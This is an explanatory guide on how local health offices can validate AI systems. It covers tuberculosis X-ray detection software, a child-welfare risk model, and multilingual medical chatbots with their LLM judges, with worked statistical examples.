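Here n is the number of true cases, p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138. Finding 138 cases means screening about 6,900 people at 2% prevalence, or about 27,600 at 0.5%.

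The 14 clinics see 60,000 adults a year, so they would screen 6,900 in about six weeks. But all 6,900 would need a sputum test, including those the program cleared. At $10 a test, that would cost $69,000. Specificity is much cheaper to measure, because nearly everyone in the sample is free of tuberculosis. About 320 such people are enough to estimate a specificity of 70% within 5 points.

An office that can accept a margin of error of 10 percentage points needs only about 35 cases, or 1,700 people at 2% prevalence. A sample that size would usually distinguish a program that catches 90% of cases from one that catches 60%, but not from one that catches 80%. For a first check on a system nobody has tested locally, I would take the smaller sample and use the savings to include more clinics.

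Patients at the same clinic share an X-ray machine and its operator, so a sample of 6,900 from one clinic contains less information than the formula assumes. The office should include every eligible patient on randomly chosen days at several clinics, including the ones with the oldest machines. If staff choose the patients, they will tend to pick those who are easy to X-ray and likely to come back.

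### A reference answer that does not depend on the software

A validation needs a trusted answer for each person, which researchers call the reference standard. For tuberculosis, this is usually a molecular test of sputum, such as Xpert, or a culture, in which a laboratory grows the bacteria. If the reference is a radiologist's opinion, the study measures agreement with radiologists, and a case that both the radiologist and the software miss counts as a correct result.

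Most programmes test only the people the software flags, so they don't find the cases it misses, and a naive calculation would give a sensitivity of 100%. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, show how much the sensitivity estimate depends on the people who are not tested. They screened 52,835 people in Uganda with portable X-ray machines and a program called qXR, which gives scores from 0 to 1. For most of the study they asked for sputum from everyone who scored 0.1 or more, far below the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5. The laboratory found 382 positive samples, but the team did not ask for sputum from the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1.

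Sung and colleagues had to assume how many of the nearly 44,000 people with almost clear X-rays had tuberculosis. Sensitivity at the manufacturer's threshold was 79.1% if 0.1% of them had it and 65.6% if 0.3% did, a difference of fewer than 90 undetected cases. The higher sensitivity is more credible because 0.3% is the estimated prevalence for Uganda as a whole, and people with almost clear X-rays should have less tuberculosis than that. An earlier Ugandan study that tested everyone also supports the 0.1% assumption. Even at 79.1% sensitivity, the manufacturer's threshold would miss about one case in five.

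An office can reduce this uncertainty by testing some of the people the program clears. Suppose the 14 clinics screen 6,900 people, the program flags 2,150, and sputum tests find 124 cases among them. The program clears the other 4,750. The office tests all 500 of these who scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are most likely, and a random 500 of the remaining 4,250. It finds 8 cases in the first group and 1 in the second. Each person in the random sample represents 8.5 people, so the program missed an estimated 8 + 8.5, or 16.5, cases, and its estimated sensitivity is 124 ÷ 140.5, or 88%.

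This takes 1,000 extra tests instead of 4,750, but the estimate is less certain than it looks. It would have been 94% if the random sample had contained no cases, and 83% if it had contained two. The office should publish that range.

In Uganda, about 10% of people asked for sputum did not produce any, and leaving them out will bias the result if they differ from the others. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (2024) tried six ways of handling people without a reference test in a national survey in Lesotho. A small office can at least calculate the result twice, assuming first that few of the missing people had the disease and then that many did.

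Laboratory staff also shouldn't know the scores. The Ugandan team sent samples without the X-ray results, so the program couldn't influence how a technician read a borderline sample. Borderline samples are common. Of the 382 positives, 81 were "trace" results, the faintest positive result on the test. An office should decide how to count these before it sees the data.

### Choosing the threshold

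WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021) is a toolkit for national tuberculosis programmes that have decided to use CAD software. The 2026 review summarises the approach in WHO's guidance as choosing a target sensitivity, then running a short study on ordinary patients to find the threshold that meets it and how many further tests that threshold leads to. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, consider the toolkit the most rigorous method available, but think it demands more time and research skill than some programmes have. They describe a less demanding method.

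Their team worked with the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which screened people from a truck in Tondo, a crowded and poor district of Manila. The software, CAD4TB version 7, gives scores from 0 to 100. The team chose its threshold in four steps:

1. They ran 641 stored X-rays through the software and ranked the scores. Radiologists had sent 224 of those 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The 224th highest score was 27.03, so a threshold at that point would refer the same number.
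2. They asked the laboratory how much it could handle. It could take 30 referrals a day, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35%.
3. They started at 25, deliberately a little low, and checked after two weeks. The software was referring 37.5% of people, so they raised the threshold to 28.
4. After nearly eight months they looked at test results by score. Only 7 of 473 samples from people who scored 28 to 31 were positive, so they raised the threshold to 32.

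The Manila results show what each choice costs. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Extra tests for each extra case, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (manufacturer's) | 639 | 252 | – |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 10 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 30 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 57 |

At the manufacturer's recommended threshold, MSF would have missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%. (The paper's discussion gives 15.5%, which appears to include only the cases lost between thresholds of 50 and 60.) Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 finds another 62 people with tuberculosis and takes about 10 tests for each, which most programmes would consider a very good use of tests. Finding the last seven cases takes 57 tests each, and whether that is justified depends on what else the laboratory could do with those tests.

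In the Manila method, people who scored below 28 had a sputum test only if they reported symptoms, so the 340 cases leave out any among low scorers without symptoms. Matching the radiologists' referral rate also doesn't mean that the software refers the same people, or the right ones. An office could check for missed cases at modest cost by adding the sample of cleared patients described above.

It is also fair to object that setting a threshold by laboratory capacity turns a shortage of machines into a medical rule. Carnimeo and colleagues answer that many people in Tondo move often for work, so if the laboratory had a backlog, some would leave before their results arrived. But capacity can be increased, and MSF bought two more testing machines and hired technicians to run them. A ministry that sets a threshold this way should publish the number of cases it expects to miss, so that people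 can argue for a bigger laboratory.

If an office tries many thresholds on a small sample, picks the best, and reports the sensitivity from that sample, the figure will be somewhat too high because the threshold did well partly by chance. To avoid this, the office should check the chosen threshold on new patients, as MSF did in its first two weeks.

### Cheaper designs and the bias each brings

Stored images save the most time. The Manila team needed no new patients for its first threshold, and an office can run hundreds of images in a day. But clinics may have kept only the good images, or replaced the machine that made them since then. If the images come from a public library, the vendor may have trained the program on them, in which case the test measures how well the program memorized them. An office should use images from its own clinics that the vendor has never had, including blurred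 ones.

An enriched sample contains a much higher proportion of cases than the population does. An office could use stored images from 138 confirmed patients and 323 people without tuberculosis, rather than screen 6,900 people to find 138 cases. The 461 images give the same margins of error on paper, but they make the positive predictive value look far too high. With 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, 124 of the 221 people flagged in this sample would be true cases, or 56%. In a district with 2% prevalence, the figure would be 5.8%. The office therefore has to recalculate the predictive value from sensitivity, specificity and the real prevalence.

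Testing on hospital records can also inflate sensitivity. Confirmed patients in those records are often very ill, with damage that any reader would see, while screening is meant to find people at an earlier stage. The healthy comparison group may be unusually healthy, which also makes the software look better than it is. According to the 2026 review, enriched or vendor-selected data can overstate accuracy.

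Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing the cases more carefully. One comparison of 11 products, summarised by the Stop TB Partnership, used an enriched sample of 774 people drawn from a survey of tuberculosis in the South African population, so its cases did not all come from hospital wards. *Validation of several TB-CAD chest-X-ray applications in individuals with presumptive TB* combined an enriched sample with a second group of patients enrolled as they arrived at health centres in Delhi. A small office could do this on a smaller scale, using the enriched sample to reject a poor product in a week and new patients to set the threshold.

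### Image quality and workflow

Testing a diagnostic program on stored images can't show how it will work for a nurse with a queue of patients. Google's program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, had done very well on stored photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports what Google researchers then observed in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and the program rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months as too poor to grade. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

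Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later tested the program on more than 7,600 Thai patients and found that it caught about 91% of sight-threatening cases, so its accuracy was not the problem (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, 2022). A validation that excluded the rejected images would have shown good accuracy but missed the extra journeys.

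The same thing could happen at the X-ray clinics. Suppose the program can't read 21% of images and catches 90% of cases in the rest. If staff send people with unreadable images home, the program catches only 71% of all cases. If staff send them all for a sputum test, it catches 92%, but specificity falls from 70% to 55% and the laboratory gets many more samples. The office should therefore count every patient who arrives, record what staff do with unreadable images, and measure how long results take on an ordinary day.

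Staff also need time to adapt. In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, Carnimeo reports interviews in which staff on the Manila project described the change in their roles as difficult at first. The results of a test in the first week would partly reflect that difficulty.

### When the system predicts the wrong thing

All these checks rely on the system predicting the thing people care about. Officials describe the score from the Latin American child-welfare model, whose auditors could never publish their full report, as a child's risk of having their rights violated. The model actually predicts a proxy for that risk, which is entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that their audit team tested five possible proxies and found that the builders chose this one because it was the easiest to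 predict, not because it was the closest to the harm.

Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme. The programme may be full, a judge may decide against separation, or the agency may never hear of the child. A model that predicted separations perfectly would still miss these children. Gavi's article describes a similar error in the United States, where an algorithm used past spending on health care as a measure of medical need. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores.

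Even for separations, the headline figure of 0.94 for ranking gives little idea of what caseworkers experience. Local offices receive alerts only in pilot areas, but the audit's rates (0.3% of children separated, 73% of those detected, 5% of all children flagged) can be applied to all 3.9 million children as an illustration. The model would flag 195,000 children, of whom roughly 8,500 would be separated, a positive predictive value of about 4.4%. It would miss about 3,200 of the roughly 11,700 separated children.

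The area under the curve doesn't depend on prevalence, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not strictly correct when they write that the rarity of separations inflates the 0.94. But when separations are this rare, even a model that ranks children very well produces mostly false alerts. A flagged child is still nearly 15 times as likely to be separated as a child picked at random. That might justify a supportive phone call to 195,000 families, but it would not justify investigating them all, or ignoring a child because the model gave a low score.

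The auditors sensibly recommended telling caseworkers the detection rate instead of the 0.94. I would also give them the positive predictive value, because the detection rate shows how often the system misses children but not how often it wrongly flags families.

An office could test the target itself by drawing a random sample of children from all score levels and asking experienced social workers to assess each child's situation without seeing the score. Hiding the score is essential because if an alert leads to a visit and the visit leads to a separation, the model will appear to have been right. A child with a relative who had been through the protection agency was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. This may reflect real risk in some families, but it could also mean that one contact with the agency leads to another.

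### Checking subgroups

An average can hide a group for which the system works badly or that was never in the data, like the 16- and 17-year-olds whom the child-welfare model scores. Before sampling, an office should list the groups the system will score, compare them with the people in the vendor's studies, and recruit people from any missing groups. If it can't test a group, it can tell the deployer not to use the score for that group.

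Removing a sensitive characteristic from the data does not remove the bias. The builders of the child-welfare model excluded indigenous status, but the auditors still found higher predicted risk for indigenous children (a ratio of 1.0 on their scale) than for others (0.78). Other variables can carry much of the same information. For example, scores rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell, and both may be related to indigenous status. Leaving the characteristic out mainly made the disparity harder to see. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status to evaluate the model, but not using it as an input.

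Comparing average scores doesn't prove whether the model is right or wrong about a group, because true risk may differ between groups. The auditors found that the model predicted high risk for citizens at 1.62 times the rate for foreign children, although migrant children were probably at greater risk and less visible in the records. An office needs to compare sensitivity and positive predictive value across groups, using a reference answer that is equally good for all of them. The agency's records can't supply that answer if it rarely hears about migrant children.

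Small samples make these comparisons difficult. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 138 true cases in each group, so checking men and women separately doubles the number needed. The audit of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital program, used 2,874 records from one hospital and divided them by age and sex. For women aged 18 to 39, the rate of missed cases was 1.43 times the reference level, outside the auditors' acceptable range of 0.8 to 1.25. This result is a good reason to warn staff, as the auditors advised, and to collect more records before redesigning the program. An office should also choose two or three groups to compare in advance. At the usual 5% significance level, comparing ten groups that are really alike gives about a 40% chance of finding at least one false difference.

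A possible remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues found that a man aged 15 to 39 with a score of 0.47 had about a 2% chance of a positive sputum test, while a woman aged 40 or over had the same chance at a score of 0.89. Older people have more lung damage from other causes, and tuberculosis was about four times as common in men as in women. Setting thresholds by age and sex means that people are tested at the same level of risk, but it may be hard to explain to an older woman why she was sent home when a young man with a lower score was tested.

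The benefit was small, with sensitivity rising from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. This difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in several of the team's other analyses. Lowering the single threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raised sensitivity from 79.1% to 89.9% but also roughly tripled referrals. For a small office, one well-chosen threshold is probably enough unless the local test finds a much larger gap between groups.

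### Making the decision

The office should write down its decision rule before it sees the results, because afterwards the vendor, the funder and its own staff will all have reasons to find them acceptable. For the X-ray program, the office might approve the system if its estimated sensitivity is at least 85% and the laboratory can handle the referrals. If sensitivity is between 70% and 85%, the office would lower the score threshold and test again. If it is below 70%, the office would stop clinics from sending anyone home based on the score alone.

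These numbers should depend on what the clinics would do without the program. Carnimeo and colleagues cite a national survey in the Philippines in which 26% of people with tuberculosis had no symptoms. Screening by symptoms alone would have caught at most 74% of the cases, so a program that caught 80% could still be an improvement in clinics with no radiologist. The comparison would be different in a hospital where a good radiologist already reads every image.

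In the example above, the estimated sensitivity was 88%, with a plausible range that included 83%, so the program passes narrowly. The office could approve it for a year, lower the threshold slightly if the laboratory has spare capacity, and repeat the test on a smaller sample after launch. The approval should name version 3.2, the threshold, the types of X-ray machine and the minimum age of 15, and it should lapse if the vendor or the clinics change any of them without a new test.

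## Testing a language model in local languages and working conditions

A sputum test shows whether the X-ray program's number was right. A chatbot answers in several sentences, and its advice can be medically sound in general but bad for the person who asked. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, give the example of a treatment that is correct in principle but useless in a rural clinic that doesn't have the drug.

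A model's advice also has to fit local rules. According to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Rwanda's community health workers follow a national decision algorithm, so advice that conflicts with it could confuse them even if a doctor elsewhere would approve. In India, a pregnancy chatbot should not speculate about the sex of a fetus, but a test written in another country might never check for this. Users also misspell words, leave out important facts and switch languages mid-sentence. An office therefore needs test questions from its own users, and graders who know the local language and health service.

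### Collecting the questions

The best test questions are ones that users have already asked. For *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) worked with an Indian WhatsApp service that sends women information for each week of pregnancy. The service had invited users to send questions before it could answer them, which gave the team 781 questions in English, Hindi and Assamese. Many were short and vague, or mixed two languages.

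A new service has to get its test questions from future users. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave 101 Rwandan health workers a day's training and asked them to record questions in Kinyarwanda on their phones. The workers sent 7,143 questions in three weeks. Nurses then rejected 1,534 (21%) that were inaudible, badly structured or too incomplete for a clinician to answer.

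That made the test easier than real use, because a live service can't reject its users' questions. When experts graded 59 of the Indian chatbot's answers, they found serious errors in two, both in response to questions that left out information. In one, the chatbot gave reassurance that depended on the stage of pregnancy, which the woman had not mentioned. An office should keep such questions in its test, and the right response is often to ask for the missing information. Cases written by clinicians are a poor substitute for users' own questions. *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on a Kinyarwanda system that sorts patients by urgency, reports finding no tool, in any language, that had been validated for judging urgency from a patient's own written words alone.

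Before collecting questions, the office should tell users in their own language who will read them and why, and that refusing won't affect the service. It should remove names, phone numbers and villages, but leave the spelling, slang and mixture of languages as they are. A rare illness can still identify someone in a small community, so only the graders should see the full set. Restricting access also keeps the questions out of the vendor's training data. In Rwanda, the researchers published 524 questions and gave the full set to a government health agency, which hosts it in a secure system.

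People who contribute to testing should be paid. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) asked five Indian civil society organisations what users need from a health chatbot. They then paid 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam 10 rupees (roughly 12 US cents) for each question they wrote and 20 rupees (roughly 23 US cents) for each answer they graded. All 15 already used chatbots regularly and all but one had been to university, so a rural health service would need to recruit more widely.

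### Writing the scoring guide

Local practitioners should write the scoring guide, because much of what makes an answer good depends on the place. Suppose a woman who is seven months pregnant writes at night that she is bleeding heavily. The guide might require the answer to send her immediately to a hospital that is open and can operate. It would count any suggestion to rest until morning as dangerous. Jha and colleagues found that neither their engineers nor their medical experts knew all the right criteria at the start. The two groups worked them out together by criticising early versions of the chatbot.

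The Rwandan and Kenyan studies scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions, likely harm and local context. Average scores help compare models but can hide a dangerous answer. If 99 answers score 4.5 and one that tells the bleeding woman to rest scores 1, the average is still about 4.5. The office should therefore set separate limits on dangerous answers before it sees any results.

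Two people should grade at least a sample independently, without knowing which model or person wrote each answer. Suppose two midwives each read 100 answers. Both call 85 acceptable and 5 dangerous, and they disagree about the other 10, with each midwife calling 5 of those dangerous. They agree on 90%, which sounds high. But each called 10 answers dangerous, and two people who did that at random would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

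kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The midwives agreed on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them called dangerous, so they should discuss the other ten and rewrite the guide before grading more.

Experts often disagree about how to grade a model's answers. In the Indian study, agreement between experts, measured by a version of kappa for graded scales, was 0.45 on correctness and 0.14 on how well an answer communicated. In the Rwandan study, the researchers dropped 18 questions because the two graders couldn't settle their disagreements. An office concerned with safety should not drop such questions, since they may be the riskiest. The Kenyan rule is better. If two physicians differed by one point, the lower score stood.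 If they differed by more and could not agree, a third decided.

### A worked test for a maternal health service

Suppose a county in western Kenya wants to offer a chatbot that answers pregnancy questions by text message. The chatbot's users write in Swahili, Dholuo, and Swahili mixed with English or Sheng, an urban slang that combines Swahili, English and other Kenyan languages.

A random sample of messages would contain too few emergencies. Only four of the 781 real questions in India triggered the chatbot's emergency response. The county therefore asks midwives to collect or reconstruct emergency messages in women's own words, and tests 80 questions in each language. The numbers in the table are invented.

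| Type of question | What counts as a failure | Limit per language | Swahili | Mixed | Dholuo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Doesn't send her to hospital now | 0 of 30 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Care needed the same day | Suggests waiting | 2 of 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Medicines | Unsafe drug or dose | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Routine | Wrong or unusable advice | 2 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average quality, 1 to 5 | | At least 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

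The chatbot meets the quality standard in all three columns but is safe enough only in Swahili. The county can't launch it only in Swahili, because women will mix in English and Sheng regardless of the instructions. The county could send all Dholuo messages to a nurse and have the vendor fix the fault behind the missed emergency in the mixed group. It could then repeat that part of the test with 30 new questions, since reusing the old ones would show only that the vendor had fixed those.

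Even in Swahili, where the test found no failures in 30 emergencies, the true rate of missed emergencies could be almost 10% (at 95% confidence). The service should therefore also tell every user which symptoms mean she should go to hospital without waiting for an answer.

Two people could each grade all 90 emergency answers and 30 of the others, and one person could grade the remaining 120, for a total of 360 gradings. At the $9.17 per grading that the Rwandan researchers paid senior doctors, this would cost about $3,300.

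The Indian team ran a similar test of its system, which used the model GPT-4-Turbo, on 150 questions based on patient profiles from its medical partners. The system missed 2 of 45 immediate emergencies and 10 of 45 cases that needed care the same day. It also raised false alarms in 9 of the 60 other cases. A later check found that some women who wrote in another language got urgent advice in English because the prepared emergency messages were in English, a fault in working conditions that a test of medical knowledge would not catch.

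### What tests in African and South Asian languages have found

The Rwandan study is the largest of these health tests in an African language, and its results are encouraging. In English, Google's Gemini-2-Flash averaged 4.56 out of 5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 4.53. Across four models, scores averaged 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda. A fifth, the specialised medical model Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. Local nurses and general practitioners scored lower than the models in both languages, mostly because their answers were brief and incomplete.

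The graders read 401 questions in English and a different 105 in Kinyarwanda, so some of the 0.15-point gap between the languages may come from the questions. The scores are also averages, so they don't show how many answers were dangerous.

Mwaniki and colleagues tested newer models on 507 cases written by nurses in three Kenyan counties. Six Kenyan family physicians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The five models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 for agreement with medical guidelines, while the Kenyan doctors who wrote answers averaged 2.86. Those doctors wrote by hand in a workshop, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The test was entirely in English, the language of Kenyan medical records, so the results support using the models with nurses but not with patients who write in Swahili.

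A smaller test shows how inconsistent grading can undermine a comparison between languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on 30 health questions in six languages. An AI model graded the English answers, while pairs of medical experts graded the others. Both models scored lowest in English, at 0.44 and 0.51 on a scale where higher is better, but the difference in grading means these scores can't be compared with the rest. The models' lower scores in Yoruba (0.54 and 0.61) than in Swahili (0.68 and 0.66) are more informative, although 30 questions is a small sample and different experts graded each language.

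The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) also found large differences between African languages. Gemini 2.0 could identify the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda or Amharic about as well as in English, but Yoruba and Wolof were among the weakest languages. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, so an office can't assume that a model handles a language well just because many people speak it. In India, Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses*, had gynaecologists grade answers to pregnancy questions from ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that quality depended on both the model and the language of the question.

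*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by national AI safety institutes of the safeguards in two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The test covered ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English and had people check the answers. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards can be weaker in less-resourced languages. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of request, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

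The exercise also showed the limits of translating a foreign test. One Telugu prompt asked whether a named person living in Yokohama was the biological parent of someone called Mika, a question few users in Hyderabad are likely to ask. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Singapore ran the tests and built the scoring tools, while Kenya graded the Swahili answers. A ministry that joins a future exercise could ask to include some of its own questions in return for its graders' time.

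The institutes first published their results in February 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models tested in all these studies. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but these studies don't show how much of the gap between languages remains, because none of them put the same questions to old and new models in the same local language. An office can find out for its own service by keeping its questions and rerunning them on each new version.

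### How far to trust an LLM judge

Human grading is too expensive for continuous use. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the researchers paid their graders. An LLM judge costs far less, but in Penda's first study the LLM judge's ratings showed a much larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did.

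The most direct evidence on local health advice comes from Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had five models grade about 3,000 answers from the Rwandan study and compared the scores with those of the six clinicians. The best model, Claude-4.1-Opus, cost about 12 cents per answer and matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 graded too harshly on eight criteria, and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded too leniently on eight. Some clinicians saw demographic bias in the answers, but the models gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding it.

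Using several judges helped only a little. The best weighted combination matched the clinicians on five criteria. The judges agreed with each other more (an average kappa of 0.53) than with the clinicians (0.22), so agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. In Kinyarwanda, GPT-5 scored more harshly and the medical model MedGemma more leniently, and both models' scores moved further from the clinicians' scores.

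Williams and colleagues gave the judges simple instructions without Rwandan guidelines, and better instructions might have helped. In the Indian study, an early version of the judge marked advice as wrong when the advice followed Indian guidelines, and it rated fluent, unsupported claims above an honest "I don't know". It agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. Agreement improved substantially after the team gave the judge the relevant guideline passages and instructed it to check answers against them instead of its own knowledge.

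Judges can also fail in languages with plenty of online text. In the institutes' joint test, the judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in Swahili. Even 5% disagreement could mean that the judge misses a third of the unacceptable answers, if 15% of all answers are unacceptable and every disagreement is over an unacceptable answer that the judge accepted.

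Language models used as judges can score either lower or higher than people do. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's scores for language lessons in ten African languages with those of native speakers. GPT-5.2 generally gave lower scores, and the differences were larger in Yoruba and Zulu. But an earlier study of GPT-4 in nine languages, described in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), found that it scored too generously, especially in less-resourced languages. That survey also cites weak agreement between model judges and people in Bengali and Odia. Of the 33 papers it reviewed, eight never checked their judge against human grades or reference answers, and some others checked it only in English.

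An office therefore has to check its judge separately in each language, and *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Statistical correction, which is part of monitoring after launch, also needs human grades in the same language. The worked test above contains only five missed emergencies, so a judge that caught four of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. To get a better estimate cheaply, midwives could write 40 dangerous answers in each language and the office could count how many the judge flags. Until a judge does well on this test, people should read every answer about an emergency. Jha and colleagues used their judge mainly to compare versions of the chatbot and left the final decision on safety to clinicians.

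### Translating into English first

Translating a question into English can help a chatbot understand it. Rutunda and colleagues first translated their questions with a Rwandan tool, and linguists had to correct about 79% of the translations. When they switched to GPT-4o, the linguists changed only about 4%. That result makes translation worth testing, although the models' higher scores in English came from questions that linguists had already checked. A live service would have no linguist to check the questions, and it would also have to translate the answers back.

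Translating the answers for an English-speaking judge is riskier, because translation can hide errors. In the joint test, one model answered the Telugu question about Yokohama with text that the graders called incomprehensible, but their estimated English translation is mostly clear sentences about a film star. A judge that saw only the English would notice the wrong facts but not that the original was unreadable. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that judging Zulu answers in English translation shifted the scores and made them more extreme, while scores for better-resourced languages changed little.

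Judging answers in their original language can also introduce bias. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) measured LLM judges' preference for text that reads like a translation and found it stronger in Amharic and Hausa than in English. A judge might therefore score stiff, unnatural advice above advice worded the way a local nurse would put it. An office can have the judge score a sample of answers both in the original language and in translation, then send those with different scores to a native speaker. People still need to read some of the answers that passed both times, because either check could miss a mistranslated drug name.

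### When users speak instead of typing

Many people would rather speak to a service than type, and some can't read. In *The 3-question test African health AI fails quite often* (2026), Okumu, the Nairobi surgeon quoted earlier, describes trying a foreign AI program meant to transcribe his consultations. When a mother from Kibera switched between Swahili and Sheng to describe her child's pain, he writes, the transcript "looked confident and was almost entirely wrong". When an older patient from Kisii switched to his own language, the program stopped transcribing. This is one clinician's account in a newspaper column, and it doesn't count the errors or name the product.

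Measurements on other recordings make the account plausible. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) tested five speech recognition systems on conversations from online videos and podcasts in which people mixed languages. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In the Swahili recordings, speakers changed language about ten times in a clip of around 20 seconds. The systems' average error rate was 38% in Swahili, 71% in Yoruba and 81% in Luganda.

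The newest general-purpose model in the test, Gemini 3.6, averaged 55% across 12 languages. The best system, Sahara V2.5, averaged 36%, compared with 60% for its previous version, so targeted training can help a great deal. But the researchers work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara. They released the recordings so others can repeat the test, but they didn't release all of their scoring rules. Okumu believes Sahara would have coped with his patients. *AfriSwitch* doesn't report results for Sheng or for consultations in a clinic, so a hospital would have to test those itself.

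An overall error rate can hide the most serious mistakes. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested systems on speech that mixed English and Yoruba. Eight of them got at least 96% of the Yoruba words wrong, compared with 33% to 46% of the English words. Some systems in the *AfriSwitch* test had the opposite problem and silently left out English phrases, which in a clinic could include the name of a drug.

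The Rwandan results don't cover any of this. The health workers spoke their questions, but nurses and linguists corrected the automatic transcripts before any model received them. A voice service without those corrections would probably do worse.

To test a voice chatbot, the office could record 100 consenting users on their own phones, in the places where they would normally call, and have a native speaker transcribe the recordings. It should count the speech recognition's errors in drug names, numbers, danger signs and words such as "not" separately from other errors. It can then give the chatbot both the automatic transcript and the correct one. If only the automatic transcript leads to a dangerous answer, the speech recognition needs fixing, and a better language model may not help. The chatbot could also read each question back and ask the caller to confirm it, which would catch some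 errors but make calls longer.

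## Measuring whether the people served are better off

A chatbot could pass every language test and still leave pregnant women no healthier. The women might stop using it after a week, or get good advice at night and have no way to reach a hospital. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, drew up its *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) with 30 experts. The playbook divides evaluation into four levels. For a tool that advises health workers, these cover whether the model answers well, whether staff use it, whether their decisions improve, and whether patients end up healthier.

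A good result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. The randomised trial of Penda Health's AI Consult tool by Agweyu and colleagues addressed all four questions, and its results were weaker on those closer to patient outcomes.

| Question | Result in the trial |
|---|---|
| Does the model answer well? | Physicians rated 918 of 1,000 red-alert outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate |
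| Do staff use it? | Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of those cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232 |
| Do decisions improve? | Physicians gave the treatment plans in the notes better ratings (odds ratio 1.71) |
| Do patients do better? | Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without |

### The first study

When Penda launched the current version in January 2025, it gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the others, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts without showing them. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits over eleven weeks. They had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rate the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After the first month, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Judging from the published figures,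 the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 50%.

The improvement depended on coaching. In the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved nearly as often as officers who couldn't see them, and the 4% reduction in treatment errors could have been due to chance. Penda then sped up the software, appointed respected colleagues as coaches and showed officers how they ranked. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among officers who couldn't see the alerts. A ministry that buys similar software without the coaching should expect results closer to those of the first month.

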